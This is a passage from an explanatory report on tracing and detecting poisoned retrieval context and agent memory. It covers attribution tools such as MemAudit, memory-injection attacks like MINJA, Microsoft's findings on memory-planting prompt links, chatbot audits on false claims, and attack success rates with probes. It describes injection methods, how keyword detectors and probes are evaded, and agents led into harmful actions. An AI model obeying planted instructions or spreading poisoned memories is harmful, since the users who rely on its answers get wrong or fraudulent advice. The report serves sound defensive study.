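*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, which ranks documents by their responsibility for a wrong answer instead of giving a yes-or-no judgement on each. It first selects a limited set of candidate documents for the reported question. It then scores each candidate by its position in the search results, its similarity in meaning to the question, and its influence on the wrong answer. A clustering algorithm separates the high-scoring documents from the rest, so the investigator doesn't have to choose a fixed threshold.

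In the supplier example, the contract and the memo would both rank high and match the question well, but only the memo would lead the model to the fraudster's number. The delivery email would score low on influence and probably on relevance too. The memo should therefore stand out, unless other documents repeat its number, since those should also score high.

Neither system can start until a user or another detector notices the error. If each person who receives the false account number has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance of at least one report after 20 answers. One report may be enough to remove the forgery for all later users. But by then the company could have paid the fraudster up to 20 times, so tracing mainly limits further damage.

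### From a harmful action to a memory

Agent memories are harder to trace because the agent keeps adding to them. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine two signals to find the memories behind a harmful action. The first comes from leave-one-out attribution, in which the software removes each retrieved memory in turn and reruns the task:

influence = harm with the memory − harm without it

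The other signal comes from the whole memory store. MemAudit links memories with similar meanings and uses a classifier to find contradictions between them. A memory that strongly contradicts its close neighbours gets a high anomaly score. MemAudit then puts both scores on a common scale, adds 60% of the influence score to 40% of the anomaly score, and removes the memories with the highest totals.

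Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversations with an agent. They used two tasks, answering multiple-choice questions and shopping online. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded with GPT-4o after each method had removed memories.

| Method | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 70% | 83% |
| Random removal | 74% | 87% |
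| Influence only | 32% | 48% |
| Anomaly only | 46% | 47% |
| Both signals | 0% | 0% |

The combination also reduced attack success to zero with GPT-4o-mini on both tasks and with DeepSeek on shopping. For DeepSeek on questions, the paper reports attack success of 10% in its main results but 0% in a later table, for the same share of poisoned memories.

These results depend heavily on the weight given to each signal. When GPT-4o answered questions, the attack success rate was 34% with a 40% weight on influence, 0% at 60% and 29% at 80%. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for their main results, so a company with different data might not find such a favourable setting.

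The tests also gave MemAudit a clear measure of harm. On the questions, for example, the software checked for answer labels that only the attack would produce. Someone investigating the supplier payment would need to know the correct account number to score each rerun. They would also need a record of which memories the agent had read, or a way to repeat the retrieval. Leong showed that logs of tool calls can omit memories inserted by the surrounding software.

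MemAudit stopped working when poisoned memories became common. In the question-answering test with GPT-4o, attack success after the audit was 0% when a fifth of the memories were poisoned, 60% at a quarter and 90% at a half. In the shopping test, it rose from 0% to 87% as the poisoned share increased from 15% to 24%. Once several poisoned memories support the same false claim, they no longer contradict their neighbours, and removing any one of them changes little. The same could happen in a large, mostly clean store if the agent had only a few memories about the supplier and most of those were false.

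Agents can create these extra copies themselves. *MemoryDojo* followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems while agents powered by GPT-5.6 Luna carried out further tasks. With the basic version of the attack, the agents pursued the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Of the retrievals that returned poisoned material, 18% to 40% included entries the agents had written or rewritten after the original poisoning. Deleting only the original entry would have left these in place.

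An investigator who had identified the forged memo could use MemLineage's ancestry records to list the memories derived from it for removal, but any whose link was missing would remain in the store. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory when poisoning is too widespread for selective removal. If an agent had stored 100 memories a day since reading the memo three weeks earlier, restoring a copy from before that date would erase about 2,100 entries, most of them probably genuine.

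## What has been observed in deployed systems

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the poisoned text themselves, so they can count how much of it a detector misses. People who study deployed systems usually see either attempts to plant text, in security logs, or wrong answers, in chatbot audits. Few sources link particular attempts to particular wrong answers.

### Promotional links in email

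In February 2026, Microsoft described how companies try to make AI assistants recommend them. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and they spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One was a security vendor.

Most major assistants accept links that open them with a prompt already filled in, and a website can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The prompt contains an instruction to summarize the page, but also one to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to cite it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft thinks the practice spread so quickly because website owners can create these buttons with free tools.

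The assistant receives this prompt through the user's own input box, so a memory system that tracks where each instruction came from could record the user as its source. Filters such as AM-Sentry treat the user as the most trusted source.

The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many memories changed or whether any assistant later gave different advice. It said the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier based on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

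Microsoft also didn't say how many AI-related links it had reviewed, so the study gives no base rate. The count probably omits many attempts, because a button on a web page would appear in email traffic only if someone emailed its link.

### Searching for keywords

Microsoft gave security teams three search queries for finding such links. The queries look for links to AI assistants that carry a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". One searches emails, one searches Teams messages, and the third finds users who clicked a matching link. Analysts can search up to 30 days of raw data, but a planted memory may last much longer. A recorded click shows that someone opened the link, but not that the assistant stored anything.

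The keywords are suited to detecting crude promotion because the prompt has to tell the assistant to remember something, and all the prompts Microsoft found did so. But Microsoft didn't explain how its researchers found these prompts in the traffic. If they searched for the same keywords, they would have missed any prompts without them.

Legitimate links can also match Microsoft's queries. If a colleague shares a link that asks an assistant to summarise a report on the future of solar power, the link will match because it contains the word "future". Microsoft published no false-positive rate for them.

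The forged supplier memo would not match, because it is a file and not a link to an assistant. Searching the company's files for the same words wouldn't help either, since a memo can contain a false account number without an instruction to remember it. Adding words such as "bank" and "account" to the search would catch the memo, but would also catch most genuine correspondence about payments.

### What Copilot checks and records

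In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. The description covers both working features and plans.

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classifiers remove suspected injections before Copilot stores a memory | In use |
| A check compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted | Copilot "is designed to run" it |
| The audit log records that a memory has changed | In use |
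| Records link a source to a memory and then to later behaviour | Goal |
| Each memory carries details of its origin | Design principle |
| The system checks a memory again for age and tampering before using it | Design principle |

Microsoft gave no recall or false-positive rate for the checks. The supplier memo could pass both because it contains no injected instruction for a classifier to remove, and if an employee asked Copilot to remember the supplier's new details, storing the false number would match what the employee wanted.

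The log entry records when a memory changed, but the change may come long after Copilot read the harmful text. Microsoft described a hypothetical attack, similar to cases security researchers had reported, in which a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, with no immediate effect. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and Copilot stores the attacker's text in its memory. An investigator who looked only at the conversation in which the memory changed would miss the document. The planned link between source and memory would solve this.

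Security teams can already combine the log entry with other records, for example by looking for memories that changed within a few minutes of a click on a suspicious link. This would bring them closer to counting successful writes instead of attempts, but it would not show whether the assistant's advice changed.

### False claims put to public chatbots

Chatbot audits start from the answers. Auditors ask chatbots about claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false, then compare the answers with the fact-checks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news for the January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It found that the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary does not give an overall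 rate.

The January rate was lower than the year before but higher than in 2024. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Part of that rise may have occurred because chatbots answered more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that in 2024 most of them declined most questions about news and politics.

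In the 2025 audit, testers presented each claim in a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. An average over all three mixes ordinary use with deliberate misuse. A chatbot can write false propaganda on request even if nobody has poisoned its context.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR reporters worked with NewsGuard to write one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They left out malicious prompts. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time.

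NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures. For example, when reporters asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did not warn until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

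The reporters also checked ordinary search results and counted a first page as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

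### Why an answer is wrong

These audits show that chatbots give wrong answers, which can have several causes. The chatbot may have retrieved a false page, learned the claim in training, accepted the premise of a leading question or made something up. Only the first of these is context poisoning. To identify the cause, an auditor would need to see the pages the chatbot had read, or at least repeat the question with web search turned off.

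A chatbot's citations don't fully show which sources it used. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. In NPR's own test, one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false claim than when it succeeded. False pages may have misled Claude, but a lack of good sources could also have caused both the citations and the errors.

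### Deliberate seeding or a lack of good sources

Researchers disagree about how falsehoods reach chatbots from the Pravda network, a set of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The non-profit called this "LLM grooming", a term that covers both planting text in future training data and planting pages for chatbots to find when they search the web.

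NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and published the results in March 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of their responses, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to figures quoted by infoDOCKET (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. They argued instead that chatbots run into "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only poor sources, even if nobody set out to deceive it.

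Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from ten prompts, most of them about narrow or obscure claims. The other three prompts, which were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, produced no Pravda citations. They argue that successful grooming should have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of prompt.

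The table shows how much the audits' results and methods differ.

| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda claims, March 2025 | 10 | 15 claims | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, eight times each | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 claims | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 30 questions on 15 claims | About 25% failed to debunk it |

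The chatbots, prompts and definitions of failure all changed from one audit to another, so the figures don't show a trend. The 5% figure is less precise than it would be with 416 independent answers, because repeated answers to the same prompt tend to agree. About two-thirds of the 21 false answers came from Gemini.

The concentration on obscure subjects is consistent with both explanations. A planted page has the best chance of reaching a chatbot when few other pages cover the subject, so a deliberate campaign would also succeed mostly in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. An article in Lawfare attributes some failures to false stories that had already spread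 widely online and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

The two explanations call for different responses. Blocking the Pravda sites would reduce the effect of seeding, while a data void would remain until someone published reliable information. But a detector that examines retrieved pages has to identify the same false text in both cases.

The Pravda citations are also a poor measure of harm. Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, although about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". The other 17 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. An alarm triggered by Pravda links would therefore have caught four of the 21 false answers and flagged 30 answers that did not support the claim.

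### Pages planted by reporters

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes publishing a page on a little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself in first place. The page cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking to people who asked. Because Germain had invented the claim, the chatbots could not have learned it in training.

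Germain also invented a group of traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them during an interview with Germain, Google's AI summary named two of the fictional officers and described their tricks. These cases are better evidence of context poisoning than the chatbot audits, because the false claims had a known origin and had not circulated before.

These cases don't show how often such attempts succeed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a similar page naming herself hot-dog champion, but the AI system still named Germain. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage because other pages had repeated it, including a BBC article that explained it was false. Notopoulos's page also had to compete with existing material, whereas Germain's had filled a data void.

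The hot-dog page would be hard to detect from its text, which contained no instructions to a model. A closed-book answer would not contradict it, since no model had information about such a contest, and a groundedness check would approve any answer that repeated the ranking. Provenance is more useful, because the page's author was also its winner and no independent source confirmed the result. But many honest pages about small businesses or local events also have only one source, so a system that rejected every single-source page would lose a lot of useful information.

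### Developers' own figures

Developers test their models against injected instructions before release and report some of the results in system cards, the safety documents published with a model. Anthropic reported several such tests in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. Some used "probes", detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The table shows the attack success rates.

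| Test | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | – |
| Fixed set of attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | 2.6% | 0% |

In the adaptive tests, attackers had 200 attempts per coding scenario, and the security company Gray Swan had trained them on those same scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers would know less about their target and would risk detection with each attempt. In the browser test, the protection also included a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls.

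Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by about 77%. But at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. The probes would do much more to stop an attacker who can try only once than one who can keep trying. They helped less with Claude Sonnet 5, cutting successful attempts by 19% when the model used extended reasoning and by 7% when it didn't. Anthropic reports no false-positive rate for the probes in these tests, so nobody can calculate how many of their alerts would be real.

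When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers block a request, an older model can answer instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack happened when the older model answered, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this weakness in the deployed system.

These injection tests cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. They don't measure whether a memory planted in one session changes behaviour in another, or whether the model treats a plain false statement in a document as true. The figures also describe a model that Anthropic has since updated (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

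How a developer presents such figures can affect how readers understand them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises an earlier card for placing a reassuring headline above its disclosure that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. It also found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines.

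### Where field and laboratory results differ

Laboratory attacks often succeed at much higher rates than false claims do in public chatbots. Zou and colleagues' planted passages worked about 90% of the time, while the audits found failure rates between 5% and 35%. These figures measure different things, because Zou and colleagues knew that the corpus contained passages written for each question. The auditors asked about claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and didn't know whether a chatbot had retrieved a false page. Germain's test was closer to laboratory conditions, because the page answered a specific question that no other page covered.

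Microsoft found openly worded instructions from companies promoting themselves, whereas laboratory studies also include false facts in ordinary prose. Dash and colleagues found that injection detectors are much worse at catching poison written this way. Such false facts could therefore be common in deployed systems without appearing in Microsoft's count.

None of these field sources measures a detector's recall, because that requires counting the cases the detector missed. Suppose a company's keyword search flags 50 poisoned links among a million, and an analyst reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged links and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged links, or about 3,000, could be poisoned, so the search's recall could be below 2%. To show that the search had found at least half of the poisoned links, the analyst would have to read about 60,000 unflagged links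 and find none poisoned.

A company could estimate the recall of its own detector with fewer resources by planting test cases. It might put 100 harmless false notes into test accounts, some containing explicit instructions and others written as ordinary business prose, and count how many the detector flagged. The resulting figure would apply only to the kinds of poison the company had thought to include.
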